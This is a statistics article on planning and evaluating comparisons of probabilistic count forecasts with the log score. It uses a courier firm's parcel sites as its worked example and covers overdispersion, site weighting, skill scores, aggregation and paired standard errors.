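| 100 | 0.47 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 4.69 | 3.01 | 1.56 | 0.94 |
| 1,650 | 7.74 | 3.87 | 2.00 | 0.98 |
| 3,360 (city-centre site) | 15.8 | 5.5 | 2.85 | 0.998 |

At 10 events, the correct model is only slightly more likely than not to score higher. The village shop has a volume of 0.56, so it receives no parcels 57% of the time, and the lower forecast always scores higher when that happens. So if model B is 10% too low there, the correct model scores lower more often than higher. At one parcel every hundred days, the shop would need about 450 years of data to reach 1,650 events.

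*Likelihood Based Study Designs for Time-to-Event Endpoints* (Blume and Choi, 2017) gives a general approximation to the probability of misleading evidence, which is the probability that the likelihood favours the wrong hypothesis by a factor of k or more. Setting k = 1 gives the chance that the wrong model scores higher, which here is Φ(−e√V/2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For 1,000 events and e = 0.1, the approximation is 0.057 and the exact value is 0.06. The paper is about clinical trials, where the sample size calculation also depends on the number of events rather than the number of patients, just as the courier firm needs to count parcels rather than days.

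A ratio of 2 is a reasonable target, since the better model then scores higher about 98% of the time. Setting e√V/2 equal to 2 gives the general rule

V ≈ 16/e².

| Model B too high by | Expected lead of A per event (nats) | Events for a ratio of 2 | 16/e² | Days at 60 parcels a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0012 | 6,510 | 6,400 | 108 |
| 10% | 0.0047 | 1,650 | 1,600 | 28 |
| 20% | 0.0177 | 425 | 400 | 7 |
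| 50% | 0.0945 | 74 | 64 | 1 |

Particle physicists have a similar planning problem when they look for s extra events on top of an expected background of b. *Asymptotic formulae for likelihood-based tests of new physics* (2010) gives the expected significance, in standard deviations, as

√( 2 · ( (s + b) · log(1 + s/b) − s ) ).

The part of the formula multiplied by 2 is the mean of D when a model that expects s + b events is compared with one that expects b, and the first model is right. *Discovery Sensitivity for a Counting Experiment with Background Uncertainty* (2026) checks the formula against simulations for 2, 5 and 10 extra events. The formula is much more accurate than the common shortcut s/√b unless the excess is small compared with the background.

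For a background of 900 and an excess of 100, the expected significance is 3.3, but the mean of D is only 1.6 times its standard deviation. The significance measures how far the true volume is from model B's forecast. The ratio of D's mean to its standard deviation is about half as large because it measures the distance to the break-even count, which is about half as far away. A firm that only wants to show that model B's total is wrong therefore needs about 4/e² events, a quarter of the number it needs for a secure lead of A over B.

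### Errors in both models, and errors that change from day to day

In practice, neither model is exactly right, which can make the comparison easier or harder. Suppose model B is 10% too high. If model A is 5% too high, reaching a ratio of 2 takes about 715 events, compared with 1,650 if model A were exactly right. The two forecasts are closer together, which reduces the noise in their score difference more than it reduces the expected lead. If model A is 5% too low, reaching the same ratio takes about 7,450 events. When the true volume is exactly at the break-even count, the expected lead is zero. The models are then equally good by the log score, and more data won't separate them, even though one forecast is too high and the other too low.

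The formula for D also assumed a constant ratio between the forecasts. When the ratio varies, the daily means and variances have to be added up separately, and for small errors V · e² becomes the sum of each day's volume times its squared error. Two models with almost the same total can then have very different expected scores. Suppose the city-centre site gets 30 parcels instead of 60 on each of two holidays. Model A forecasts this, model B forecasts 60, and they agree on the other 54 days. Model B's total is less than 2% too high, and a constant error of that size would give model A an expected lead of about 0.5 nats. The expected lead from the two holidays is 18.4 nats, with a standard deviation of 5.4. The firm should therefore use daily forecasts in the calculation, not totals for the period.

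### Overdispersed counts

All the standard deviations above assume that the counts have Poisson variance. Suppose instead that the site's total for the period follows a negative binomial distribution with mean 1,000 and r = 10, as might happen if local conditions raise or lower the site's rate for weeks at a time. The variance is then 1,000 + 1,000²/10 = 101,000 instead of 1,000. With the same two Poisson forecasts of 1,000 and 1,100, model A's expected lead is still 4.7 nats, but the standard deviation of the difference rises from about 3 nats to about 30. The ratio of the expected lead to the standard deviation falls from 1.56 to 0.15, and the probability that model A scores higher falls from 0.94 to 0.60.

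The loss is easier to judge as a smaller volume. The ratio is the same as at a Poisson site with an effective volume of

V / (1 + V/r), or equivalently V² divided by the variance of the total.

With V = 1,000 and r = 10, the effective volume is 9.9 events. It never exceeds r, however busy the site is, so when a site's total has r = 10, its score alone can never reveal a 10% error.

Overdispersion also makes large leads for the wrong model more common. Blume and Choi cite a general result that the likelihood favours the wrong hypothesis by a factor of k or more with probability at most 1/k. A wrong model should therefore lead a right one by 3 nats or more at most 5% of the time. Model B does so about 0.6% of the time in the Poisson version of the example, but about 36% of the time in the overdispersed version, where the guarantee no longer applies because neither Poisson forecast is the true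 distribution.

If both models instead issue negative binomial forecasts with r = 10, the expected lead shrinks to 0.044 nats and the standard deviation to 0.29. The ratio is still 0.15, so the better-specified forecasts provide no more information about the means, but they do keep the site from adding 30 nats of noise to the total over all sites.

How much a longer period helps depends on how long the disturbances last. If the city-centre site's daily counts vary independently with r = 10, the variance is seven times the Poisson value for each day and for the total, whatever the length of the period. The 3,360 parcels then give about as much information as 480 would under a Poisson distribution. The ratio for a 10% error falls from 2.85 to 1.08, and the firm needs about 193 days instead of 28 to bring it to 2. The total has an r of 560, which is 56 times the daily value. If a disturbance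 lasts the whole period, r for the total does not grow with the number of days, and extra days give little more information.

Real counts can lie between these extremes. Werner, Zechar and colleagues (2010), in *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts*, counted Italian earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 and above from 1907 to 2006. The counts had a mean of 8.55 and a variance of 23.73 over five-year periods, and a mean of 17.10 and a variance of 64.54 over ten-year periods. If the whole country is treated as one site, the effective volume is 3.1 for five years and 4.5 for ten. If the five-year counts were independent, the ten-year volume would be 6.2. At this rate, even for a model that forecasts twice the true number of earthquakes, the ratio would take about 45 years to reach 2.

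These figures are uncertain because they come from only 20 five-year periods. Werner and colleagues fitted r = 6.5 to those periods, with 95% bounds from −0.4 to 13.4. But the counts do vary widely, with three earthquakes in 1988–1992 and ten in 1998–2002. A Poisson forecast of 6 would have scored 1.5 nats higher than one of 8.55 in the earlier period and 1.0 nats lower in the later one.

A similar gap appears in the comparison by Brehmer and colleagues. Their LM model led their FCM model by 0.25 nats per earthquake, or 464 nats in total. The seven-day forecasts overlap and count each earthquake about seven times, so this is about 66 nats from some 260 distinct earthquakes. If the lead's variance were twice its mean, as for Poisson counts with LM correct, the lead would be almost six standard deviations. Their test, which estimates the noise from the daily scores, gives 1.56. The estimate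 of six is rough, because LM is not exactly right and the variance rule holds only for small differences, but the clustering of earthquakes probably explains much of the gap.

### More sites, longer periods and larger differences

The ratio is approximately e√V/2, so doubling the heldout period multiplies it by 1.41 if disturbances do not persist. Doubling the number of similar sites does the same if the sites vary independently. Doubling the error doubles the ratio, as quadrupling the volume would.

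More sites also help where more volume does not. At the site with a mean of 1,000 and r = 10 for the whole period, a tenfold increase in traffic barely changes the result, but about 170 such sites together reach a ratio of 2. For the courier firm, with model A right, model B 10% too high everywhere and a daily r of 10, the calculation for 56 days is:

| Type of site | Volume | Effective volume | Expected lead of A (nats) | Standard deviation (nats) | Ratio | Sites of this type for a ratio of 2 |
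|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City centre, 60 parcels a day | 3,360 | 480 | 15.8 | 14.6 | 1.08 | 4 |
| Suburb, 5 parcels a day | 280 | 187 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 0.67 | 9 |
| Village, 0.01 parcels a day | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.003 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 2,950 |

A 10% error can't be detected reliably from any single site, but it can from a handful of busy sites combined. If model B were 20% too high, the city-centre site alone would reach a ratio of 2.1. A storm or holiday that shifts counts at every site at once would make the last column too optimistic, and it would also cause problems for the standard error of the total.

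The firm should fix the length of the heldout period in advance. If it keeps adding days until model A is ahead by any margin, A has a good chance of getting ahead at some point even if it is the worse model. Blume and Choi show that the limit of 1/k still holds when someone checks after every observation, as long as the two hypotheses were fixed beforehand. If the forecasts are correctly specified, stopping at a lead of 3 nats would therefore mislead at most 5% of the time. If the firm stops at any lead, however small, k is 1 and the limit gives no protection.

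### Finding out before scoring which sites can distinguish the models

The planning calculation needs both models' forecasts and an estimate of overdispersion, but no heldout counts. With a rolling origin, later forecasts depend on earlier heldout counts, so forecasts for an equally long block of dates before the heldout period are a cleaner choice.

1. Estimate the daily r from the training dates, measuring the spread of the counts around a model's forecasts and not around the yearly average. For quiet sites, use a value pooled over similar sites. Check whether the variance of weekly totals is about seven times the daily variance. If it is much larger, disturbances persist, and r has to come from totals over longer blocks.
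2. Assume that model A is right. For each site, add up μA · log(μA/μB) − (μA − μB) over the days to get the expected lead, and μA · (1 + μA/r) · (log(μA/μB))² to get its variance. Divide the lead by the square root of the variance.
3. Repeat the calculation with model B right, and keep the smaller of the two ratios.
4. Mark the sites where this ratio is at least 2. Only these can be expected to distinguish the models individually. The firm can still use the others in combination.
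5. If the models issue anything other than Poisson forecasts, simulate instead. Draw counts for the whole period from model A's predictive distributions, score both models on them, and repeat 1,000 times. The share of simulations in which A scores higher replaces the ratio. Then do the same with counts drawn from model B, and use the smaller share.

The simulations in the last step share any faults of the model that generates them. If that model's forecasts are too narrow, or if it draws each day independently when disturbances persist, the results will look clearer than they should. *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (2023) uses the same idea, power analysis, to find the smallest sample with which a scoring rule can detect a known error.

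Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, gave an example in which 10,000 map cells were usually too few to choose between two forecasts. The first forecast gave each cell a 0.001 probability of at least one earthquake, and the second gave a third of that, so the expected numbers of active cells were 10 and 3.3. They preferred a forecast only if a 95% confidence interval for the expected score difference excluded zero. With the log score, this required more than 11 active cells to prefer the first forecast or fewer than 2 to prefer the second. The procedure gave no preference 70% of the time when the first forecast was right and 85% of the time when the second was.

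The wrong forecast was almost never preferred, so the main risk was an inconclusive result. By the Poisson formula above, the correct forecast would have scored higher 87% and 95% of the time, but most of those leads were too small to be convincing, even though one forecast was three times the other. Serafini and colleagues point out that one can run such checks before looking at the observations, to see whether the expected amount of data could distinguish the forecasts.

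These probabilities are for planning. *Testing Hypotheses in Particle Physics* (2014) warns against using the observed likelihood ratio to calculate and report a probability of misleading evidence, because the ratio already contains the relevant evidence about the two hypotheses. So the firm would report the observed score difference at a site next to the standard deviation it planned for.

The planned standard deviation is also safer than one estimated from a quiet site's own heldout scores. If no parcels reach the village shop in 56 days and both forecasts are constant, every daily difference is the same and their estimated standard deviation is zero. A lead of 0.056 nats would then appear to have no uncertainty. Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, found a milder form of this problem when models predict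 each observation after fitting to all the others. The usual standard error was often too small when two models made similar predictions, and the comparison could not reliably detect small differences from few observations.

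## Adding up scores across sites and the weight each site gets

Scores from most single sites can't separate two good models, so the courier firm has to combine the scores from all 400 sites. The usual ways of combining them measure different things and can favor different models. In the table, D(s) is the score difference at site s over its T(s) heldout days, S is the number of sites, and N and Y are the numbers of site-days and parcels in the whole heldout set.

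| Aggregate | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Σ D(s) | How much more probability did A give to all the heldout counts together? |
| Mean per site-day | Σ D(s) / N | How much better is A on the average forecast? |
| Mean of site means | (1/S) · Σ D(s)/T(s) | How much better is A per day at a site picked at random? |
| Difference per event | Σ D(s) / Y | How much does A gain for each parcel? |
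| Weighted sum | Σ w(s) · D(s) | Which model is better if some sites matter more than others? |

Suppose the firm has 20 city-centre sites that average 60 parcels a day each, 180 suburban sites that average 5 and 200 village shops that average 0.01. Daily counts are independent and negative binomial with r = 10, and both models forecast negative binomial distributions with that r. Model A has the right means, while model B's means are 10% too high everywhere. Over 56 days, A's expected total log-likelihood is 197 nats higher than B's. That is 0.0017 nats per parcel, or 0.0088 nats per site-day, which means that A gives the observed count about 0.9% more probability than B on a geometric average.

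The summed log-likelihood difference, the mean per site-day and the difference per parcel always favour the same model, because they differ only by a positive divisor, but the mean per site-day is hard to compare between firms. If the firm added 400 village shops, the mean would halve to 0.0044, while the sum and the difference per parcel would hardly change. Seismologists, whose maps consist mostly of empty cells, report the difference per event, which they call the information gain per earthquake.

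The mean of site means equals the mean per site-day when every site has the same number of heldout days, but otherwise the two can favour different forecasts. Suppose forecast A beats forecast B by 0.02 nats a day at a shop with 56 heldout days and trails by 0.05 nats a day at a new shop with 7. The sum over site-days is 56 × 0.02 − 7 × 0.05 = +0.77, so the mean per site-day favours A, but the mean of the two site means is −0.015, which favours B. Averaging site means is noisier because it gives 7 days of evidence the same weight as 56. It makes sense mainly when the sites represent a larger population, such as shops the firm has yet to open.

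### When the sum is a joint log-likelihood

The joint probability of independent events is the product of their separate probabilities. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) uses this to show that a forecaster's summed log score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to all the outcomes together. Successive days at one site do not have to be independent for this to hold, because each rolling-origin forecast already uses the earlier counts.

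The firm issues tomorrow's forecasts for all 400 sites together, so no forecast can use another site's count for tomorrow. The sum of the forecasts' scores is a joint log-likelihood only if the model treats the sites as independent given its forecasts.

A joint forecast gives a probability to every combination of counts. Suppose the weather multiplies the rates at two suburban sites by the same random factor, which follows a gamma distribution with mean 1 and shape r = 10. Each site on its own still has a negative binomial distribution with mean μ = 5 and r = 10, but the joint probability is

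P(y1, y2) = Γ(r + y1 + y2) / (Γ(r) · y1! · y2!) · (r / (r + 2μ))^r · (μ / (r + 2μ))^(y1 + y2).

If both sites receive 10 parcels, the separate scores add up to −7.21 and the joint score is −6.41. If one site receives 10 and the other 2, the separate scores add up to −5.85 and the joint score is −6.79. The joint forecast does better on average if the shared factor is real. The sum of site scores cannot give a model credit for including that factor, because the two forecasts are identical at each site. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (Pic, Dombry and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about all scores computed one site at a time.

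### The weights hidden in the sum

A plain sum counts every site-day once, but the same relative error costs far more at some sites than at others. Let the true mean be m and the forecast mean μ = m(1 + e), with e small. For a negative binomial forecast with fixed r, the part of log P(k) that depends on μ is

k · log μ − (k + r) · log(r + μ).

The expected score is highest at μ = m, so its slope there is zero and the loss depends on its curvature. The second derivative is −k/μ² + (k + r)/(r + μ)². At μ = m its expected value is −1/m + 1/(r + m), or −r/(m(r + m)). Half the curvature times the squared error, (me)², gives

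expected loss ≈ (e²/2) · m / (1 + m/r).

As r grows, this becomes (e²/2) · m, the Poisson result for a single site. A site's weight is therefore its volume m under a Poisson forecast, and m/(1 + m/r), which never exceeds r, under a negative binomial forecast. The negative binomial weight equals the site's effective volume, so a busy, erratic site is weighted only by the information in its counts.

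The ranked probability score has no such ceiling. Its expected loss is the sum of squared gaps between the true and forecast cumulative probabilities, and a 10% error in a large mean creates gaps at many more counts than a 10% error in a small one. For Poisson forecasts at busy sites, the loss is about e² · m^1.5 / (2√π), where m is the mean and e is the relative error in it. For negative binomial forecasts, it eventually grows in proportion to m.

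Multiplying each entry in the next table by e²/2 gives the expected loss, in nats for the log score and in parcels for the ranked probability score. Because the units differ, only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| True mean | Log score, Poisson | Log score, negative binomial (r = 10) | Ranked probability score, negative binomial (r = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 12.5 |
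| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 1,750 |

For the courier firm, these weights decide which sites settle the comparison. If model B has the same small relative error everywhere, the three types of site contribute these shares of A's expected lead:

| Type of site | Log score, Poisson | Log score, negative binomial | Ranked probability score, negative binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 city-centre sites | 57% | 22% | 68% |
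| 180 suburban sites | 43% | 78% | 32% |
| 200 village shops | 0.1% | 0.3% | under 0.01% |

Changing the forecast distribution moves most of the weight from the city centre to the suburbs. Village shops make up half of all sites but get very little weight under any of the three distributions. A model can therefore forecast very badly for villages and still easily win the overall comparison, and the total score won't show the problem.

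At quiet sites the log score is still far more sensitive than scores based on absolute differences. Serafini and colleagues compare the two kinds of score for map cells where a forecast gives only the probability of at least one earthquake. The log score responds to the ratio between two forecasts, while the Brier score, which squares the difference between probability and outcome, responds to the absolute difference. Forecasts of 0.001 and 0.003 therefore get almost the same Brier score.

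### Local scale invariance

Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, call a proper score locally scale invariant if getting a forecast's centre or spread wrong by a small fraction of the true standard deviation σ worsens the expected score by an amount that does not depend on σ. They prove that the log score has this property for distributions that differ only in location and scale. For a given fraction, the loss in expected score grows in proportion to σ for the continuous ranked probability score, the version of the ranked probability score for continuous quantities, and in proportion to σ² for squared error.

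This fits with the volume weights above, because the definition measures errors in standard deviations and the firm measures them in percent. An error of 10% is 0.77 Poisson standard deviations at a site with a mean of 60, but only 0.22 at a site with a mean of 5. The log score penalizes errors equally when they are the same number of standard deviations, so it penalizes the same percentage error 12 times as much at the busy site.

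Scale dependence can also make a comparison less reliable. Bolin and Wallin simulated 500 series of 600 observations whose volatility changed over time, then checked how often each score ranked the true model above models with the wrong spread. The log score did so considerably more often than the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). A few volatile stretches dominated the average CRPS, so the rest of the data had less influence on the comparison.

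Their example with counts concerns pedestrians on 227 street segments in Stockholm. They fitted a negative binomial regression with ten explanatory variables, including the weekday, nearby schools and public transport. Removing about 20 segments with the highest expected counts, or 9% of the data, cut the average continuous ranked probability score by half. A scaled version of the score, which they propose for such cases, changed much less. It divides the forecast's average distance from the outcome by the average distance between two draws from the forecast, and adds a penalty for spread:

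−E|X − y| / E|X − X′| − ½ · log E|X − X′|

Here X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast, and higher scores are better. The score needs only simulated counts, so it can be used when a program returns no probabilities. It fails when all the draws are equal, as they often would be for a village shop.

The Stockholm example shows which sites get the most weight, but it involves only one model, so it does not show that the weighting reversed a ranking of models. Bolin and Wallin also note that their definition does not strictly cover the negative binomial, which has no separate location and scale parameters, and that they do not address dependence between observations.

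They do not claim that scale invariance is always desirable. If the counts are disease cases in counties of different sizes, removing the weight of population would give each person in a small county more weight than each person in a large one. This is mostly not a problem for Poisson forecasts under the log score when the error is in the rate per person, because the loss is then proportional to expected cases. It is a more serious problem for negative binomial forecasts, whose weights level off as expected counts grow.

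### Scoring transformed counts

Epidemiologists cannot use the log score on quantile forecasts, and large countries tend to dominate the averages of the scores they use instead. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) suggests transforming both the forecast and the observation before scoring. With a log transform, the continuous ranked probability score behaves like a relative error. It also measures how well a model forecast the epidemic's growth rate, since the logarithm of an exponentially growing case count rises in proportion to that rate. If the variance is proportional to the squared mean, the log transform also makes the expected score of a perfect forecast about the same for small and large counts. For Poisson counts, the square root does this instead.

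They tested the idea on seven models in the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly forecasts for 32 countries. For case forecasts two weeks ahead, their regression of untransformed scores on the forecast median implies that a country with a median forecast of 100,000 cases scores about 3,200 times worse than one with a median forecast of 10. After a square-root transformation, the expected scores still differ by more than a factor of ten. After a logarithmic transformation, they differ by a factor of about two, and the smaller country has the worse score. The ranking of models on a single forecast rarely changed much, but rankings based on averages changed considerably. The hub's ensemble, a combination of the submitted models, ranked first either way.

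Bosse, Abbott and colleagues added 1 to every count before taking logarithms because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The size of this offset affects how much weight each location gets. With an offset of 0.001, the smallest countries received the most weight. With an offset ten times the median count, the weights looked much as they did without any transformation. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues recommend plotting the average score by location under several offsets before choosing one. The offset can depend on past data, but scaling a forecast by the count that later occurred can make the score improper.

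A one-to-one transformation of the data does not change the difference between two models' log scores. A count of 12 parcels is the same event as a value of log(13) on the log(x + 1) scale, so it has the same probability. For continuous quantities, a transformation multiplies both models' densities at the observed value by the same factor, which cancels in the score difference. If the firm dislikes the log score's weights, it has to choose different ones explicitly.

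### Choosing the weights

Pic and colleagues restate the general result that any weighted sum of proper scores is proper if no weight is negative. The sum is strictly proper for each site's distribution if the score is strictly proper and every weight is positive. Weather forecasters, for example, often weight grid points by the cosine of their latitude because the points of a regular grid are closer together near the poles.

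Treating all sites as equally important can be the right aim. Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin (2023), in *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts*, give the example of extreme rainfall, where an accurate forecast matters as much in a dry region as in a wet one because drains and dams are adapted to local conditions. The courier firm might likewise care about village shops because each has only one shelf.

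But giving sites equal weight makes it harder to identify the better model when the quiet sites hold little information. To make the same small relative error count equally at every site, the firm would have to divide each score difference by m/(1 + m/r), which multiplies a village shop's weight by about 860 relative to a city-centre site's. In the example with 20, 180 and 200 sites, the ratio of A's expected lead to its standard deviation would fall from about 10 to about 1, so the reweighted sum would often miss the better model, which the plain sum would almost certainly identify. Reporting the plain sum separately for each type of site shows the same problem without this drawback.

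The firm must fix the weights before seeing the heldout counts. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues point out that multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it improper. If the firm weights each score by the number of parcels that arrived, to emphasise busy days, the best forecast gives each count a probability proportional to that count times its true probability. If the true distribution is Poisson with a mean of 5, the forecast with the best expected score has a mean of 6. Weights based on last year's volume do not have this effect.

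Averaging the log-likelihood difference per parcel over sites gives too much weight to sites with low counts, because it divides each site's difference by its heldout count. It also has to leave out sites with no parcels. With one count per site and a true Poisson mean of 5, the best-scoring forecast therefore has a mean of 3.9. Dividing the total difference by the total number of parcels doesn't change which model scores better, since both models share the divisor.

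### Why percentages do not suit the log score

Forecasters often report a skill score, which expresses the improvement over a reference model as a share of the reference's score:

skill = 1 − (mean penalty of A) / (mean penalty of B).

According to *Variable transformations in consistent loss functions* (2025), this form assumes a penalty that is zero for a perfect forecast. Pohle, Zahn and Lerch (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons*, explain that it is appealing because few people can interpret a difference in average scores, whereas a 10% improvement may justify a new system and a 1% improvement may not. They require the expected penalty to be positive, so they exclude the log score. A density can exceed 1, so its log penalty can be negative or zero.

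Probabilities of counts never exceed 1, so the courier firm could compute the percentage, but it would still mislead. Suppose 60 parcels arrive, A's Poisson forecast has mean 60 and B's has mean 66. The log scores are −2.97 and −3.25, a difference of 0.28 nats and a skill of 8.7%. If the program leaves out the term log y!, the scores become 185.66 and 185.38. The term cancels in the difference, which is still 0.28 nats, but not in the ratio, so the skill becomes −0.15% and A appears to be worse.

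Even when every term is included, most of the penalty is unavoidable. At a Poisson site with a mean of 60, the true distribution has an average penalty of 3.46 nats, so no forecast can be expected to get near 100%. For readers who want a percentage, the exponential of the mean score difference is more useful. In the first example, it gives 0.9% more probability per site-day.

Bolin and Wallin call skill scores improper in general, while Bosse, Abbott and colleagues accept that criticism but describe the practice as established and largely unproblematic. The disagreement matters less when every model's overall score is divided by the same reference score, because this cannot change the models' order on a given set of counts, provided the penalties are positive. Averaging site-by-site percentages can change the order, because each site is then weighted by one over its reference score, which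 depends on the heldout counts.

### Missing forecasts

Models often fail to produce a forecast for some sites or days, so their average scores are not comparable if each average covers only the forecasts that model produced. Suppose a third model, C, forecasts only the 200 village shops. Even if C and model A make identical forecasts for those shops, C's mean log score would be about −0.06 per site-day, against about −1.3 for A over all 400 sites, because the village shops' many empty days are easy to predict.

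With two models, the firm scores the site-days that both forecast. Several models can have very few site-days in common, so the scoringutils package that Bosse and colleagues described compares models in pairs. For each pair, it divides one model's mean score by the other's, using only the cases both forecast. A model's relative skill is the geometric mean of its ratios. Bosse and colleagues advise including only models that supplied at least half of the forecasts, because otherwise some pairs may share no cases. The method also requires all scores to have the same sign, which rules out many log scores of continuous quantities.

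For the log score, differences work better here too. For each pair of models, the firm can compute the mean difference per site-day on their shared cases, then average each model's differences over its opponents. Because each pair may share different cases, the results can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Publishing the number of shared cases next to each difference makes this easier to recognise.

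Comparing models only on shared cases also hides selective gaps. If model C issues no forecast when its weather data are late, and this happens mostly during storms, the comparison rarely tests it in storms. The firm still needs a forecast on those evenings, so it can fill each gap with what it would actually use, such as last year's average, and score the combination. This measures the system as the firm would run it, while the comparison on shared cases measures the model alone.

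### Scoring the added-up count

Summing the scores for each site is different from scoring a forecast of the total count. A firm that sends out vans from a depot needs to know tomorrow's total for all the depot's sites, so it can sum the counts first and score a single forecast of that total. Pic and colleagues show that scoring such a transformation of the forecast is proper but not strictly proper, because errors at different sites can cancel.

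For independent Poisson forecasts, the relationship is exact. If M is the sum of a model's site means and π(s) is the share of M that it expects at site s, the difference in summed site scores on one day splits into two parts:

[ Y · log(MA/MB) − (MA − MB) ] + Σ y(s) · log( πA(s) / πB(s) ).

Here Y is the day's total. The bracket is the score difference for the total, and the remaining sum compares how the models divide the total among the sites.

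Suppose model A is correct for the 20 city-centre sites over 56 days, with Poisson counts. Model B is 10% too high at ten of the sites and 10% too low at the other ten, and model C is 1% too high everywhere. When site scores are summed, B is expected to score 338 nats below A, and C 3.3 nats below. When the models are scored on the total count across sites, B is expected to match A, while C is still 3.3 nats below. C is therefore far better for staffing individual shops, and B is slightly better for the depot.

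The forecast of the total depends on how the sites vary together as well as on the forecast for each site. The 180 suburban sites have a combined mean of 900 parcels a day. If each site varies independently with r = 10, the total has a standard deviation of 37, but if one shared factor drives them all, it is 286. Forecasting this spread correctly requires a joint forecast or simulated totals.

In *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, Islam and Mohammed (2026) measured how much the choice of level can change a ranking, using 67 months of data from a marketplace where businesses hire technicians. Their baseline was the firm's existing forecast, which took the same month of the previous year and adjusted it for recent momentum. They then repeated the procedure on the M5 dataset of unit sales in ten Walmart stores.

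| Data and level | Rank of the baseline | Methods significantly better than it |
|---|---|---|
| Marketplace, market total | 2 of 19 | 0 |
| Marketplace, individual customers | 23 of 25 | 19 |
| M5, total sales | 1 of 7 | 0 |
| M5, each item in each store | 7 of 7 | 6 |
| M5 with five pretrained models added, total sales | 2 of 12 | 1 |
| M5 with five pretrained models added, each item in each store | 12 of 12 | 11 |

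The marketplace comparison used more methods and fewer forecast dates for customers than for the total, but the baseline still ranked second on the total and seventeenth for customers when both used the same 19 methods and dates. Unequal weights do not explain this reversal either, since weighting each customer by average monthly volume moved the baseline only from 23rd to 20th of 25. Islam and Mohammed attribute the reversal to customers' changes cancelling out in the total. In a typical month, the market total moved by 7% of its average level, while the median customer moved by 32%. A simple seasonal rule forecasts the smooth total well enough but cannot follow the changes in individual customers.

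When customers were sorted by size into 5, 25, 125 and 625 groups and the group totals were scored, the baseline's average rank fell from 5th of 19 on the total to 12th, 14th, 16th and 17th. Most of the fall came at the first split, when each group still contained more than a thousand customers. On Australian tourism data, where the individual series are already smooth, the baseline also fell, from first to last, but only one of six rivals was significantly better.

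The study is only indirect evidence about count forecasts. Its authors ranked methods by errors in point forecasts, not by log score. The marketplace data are monthly amounts of money, and although M5 consists of counts, they added them up by month. The results for totals also rest on little data, with 22 forecast dates and 126 individual errors in the marketplace case, so finding no significantly better methods there is weak evidence that none existed. The baseline placed anywhere from first to fifth on the total, depending on how the study ranked the methods. Both authors work for the company that runs the marketplace.

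Their customer table also has a gap of the kind described above. The top two methods, both neural networks, were among four that needed more history and could forecast only 10,341 of the 11,516 cases. A different method came first by average rank, but its lead was too small to matter. The baseline still lost to most of the other methods in every version of the customer comparison.

Ranking models on aggregated counts instead of individual series does not always favour simple methods. Islam and Mohammed note that in the original M5 competition, the best entries beat the benchmarks by the widest margin on the aggregated series and by only a few percent on individual items. Those entries learned from all the series at once, so which models gain from adding up the counts depends on the models being compared.

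## How certain the overall difference between two models is

Suppose the courier firm scores both models at its 400 sites over 56 days, and model A leads by 197 nats, the lead we would expect if model B's means were 10% too high everywhere. The firm may want to know whether A would still lead at the same sites next year, or whether it would also lead at sites that haven't opened yet. These questions need different standard errors because only the days change in the first, while both the days and the sites change in the second.

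Akgun, Pirotte and colleagues (2020), in *Equal Predictive Ability Tests for Panel Data*, developed tests for comparing two forecasters on many countries or firms over time. They split each score difference into parts:

d(s,t) = μ(s) + λ(s) · f(t) + ε(s,t)

Here μ(s) is model A's long-run average lead at site s, and f(t) is a shock that reaches many sites in period t, such as a storm. The factor λ(s) is how strongly the shock affects the difference at site s, and ε(s,t) is the remaining noise. Only f and ε change in a new period at the same sites, but μ(s) also changes at new sites.

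Considering only the 20 city-centre sites, suppose A's true lead is 0.05 nats a day at 12 of them and −0.04 at the other eight, an average of 0.014. Suppose also that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.27 nats per site-day and that there are no shared shocks.

| Heldout days | Standard error of the mean lead, same 20 sites | Lead divided by standard error | Standard error, new sites | Lead divided by standard error |
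|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 0.0081 | 1.7 | 0.0129 | 1.1 |
| 365 | 0.0032 | 4.4 | 0.0106 | 1.3 |
| 3,650 | 0.0010 | 14 | 0.0102 | 1.4 |

Ten years of data would determine the overall difference between the two models at the 20 existing sites. Estimating the difference at new sites would require more sites, because 20 are too few to show what a typical new site would be like.

### Paired differences and the simple standard error

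The simplest standard error treats every site-day as an independent draw. If the N score differences have a standard deviation of s, the standard error of their total is

s · √N.

Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2016), in *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC*, give this formula for cross-validated scores and point out that it treats the data points as a sample from a larger population. In the firm's example, s is about 0.13 nats and N is 22,400, so the standard error is about 19 nats, a tenth of A's lead.

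The firm needs to subtract the two models' scores on each site-day before it calculates s, because most of the variation in their totals is common to both. If a village shop that hardly ever gets a parcel gets one, both models score badly that day, and the difference between them barely changes. Model A's total log-likelihood is about −29,500 nats, with a standard error of about 89, and model B's standard error is about the same. The two 95% intervals, each about 175 nats either side of the total, overlap widely. Combining the standard errors as if the totals were independent would give 126 nats, which would make a lead of 197 look as if it could well be chance.

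Vehtari and colleagues apply the paired formula to radon measurements from 919 houses in 85 Minnesota counties. A model that used the uranium level of each county's soil scored 10.2 nats higher than a model without it, with a standard error of 5.1. They also used survey data on arsenic-contaminated wells in Bangladesh to compare two models of whether households wanted to switch to a neighbour's well. The difference was 16.4 nats, with a standard error of 4.4.

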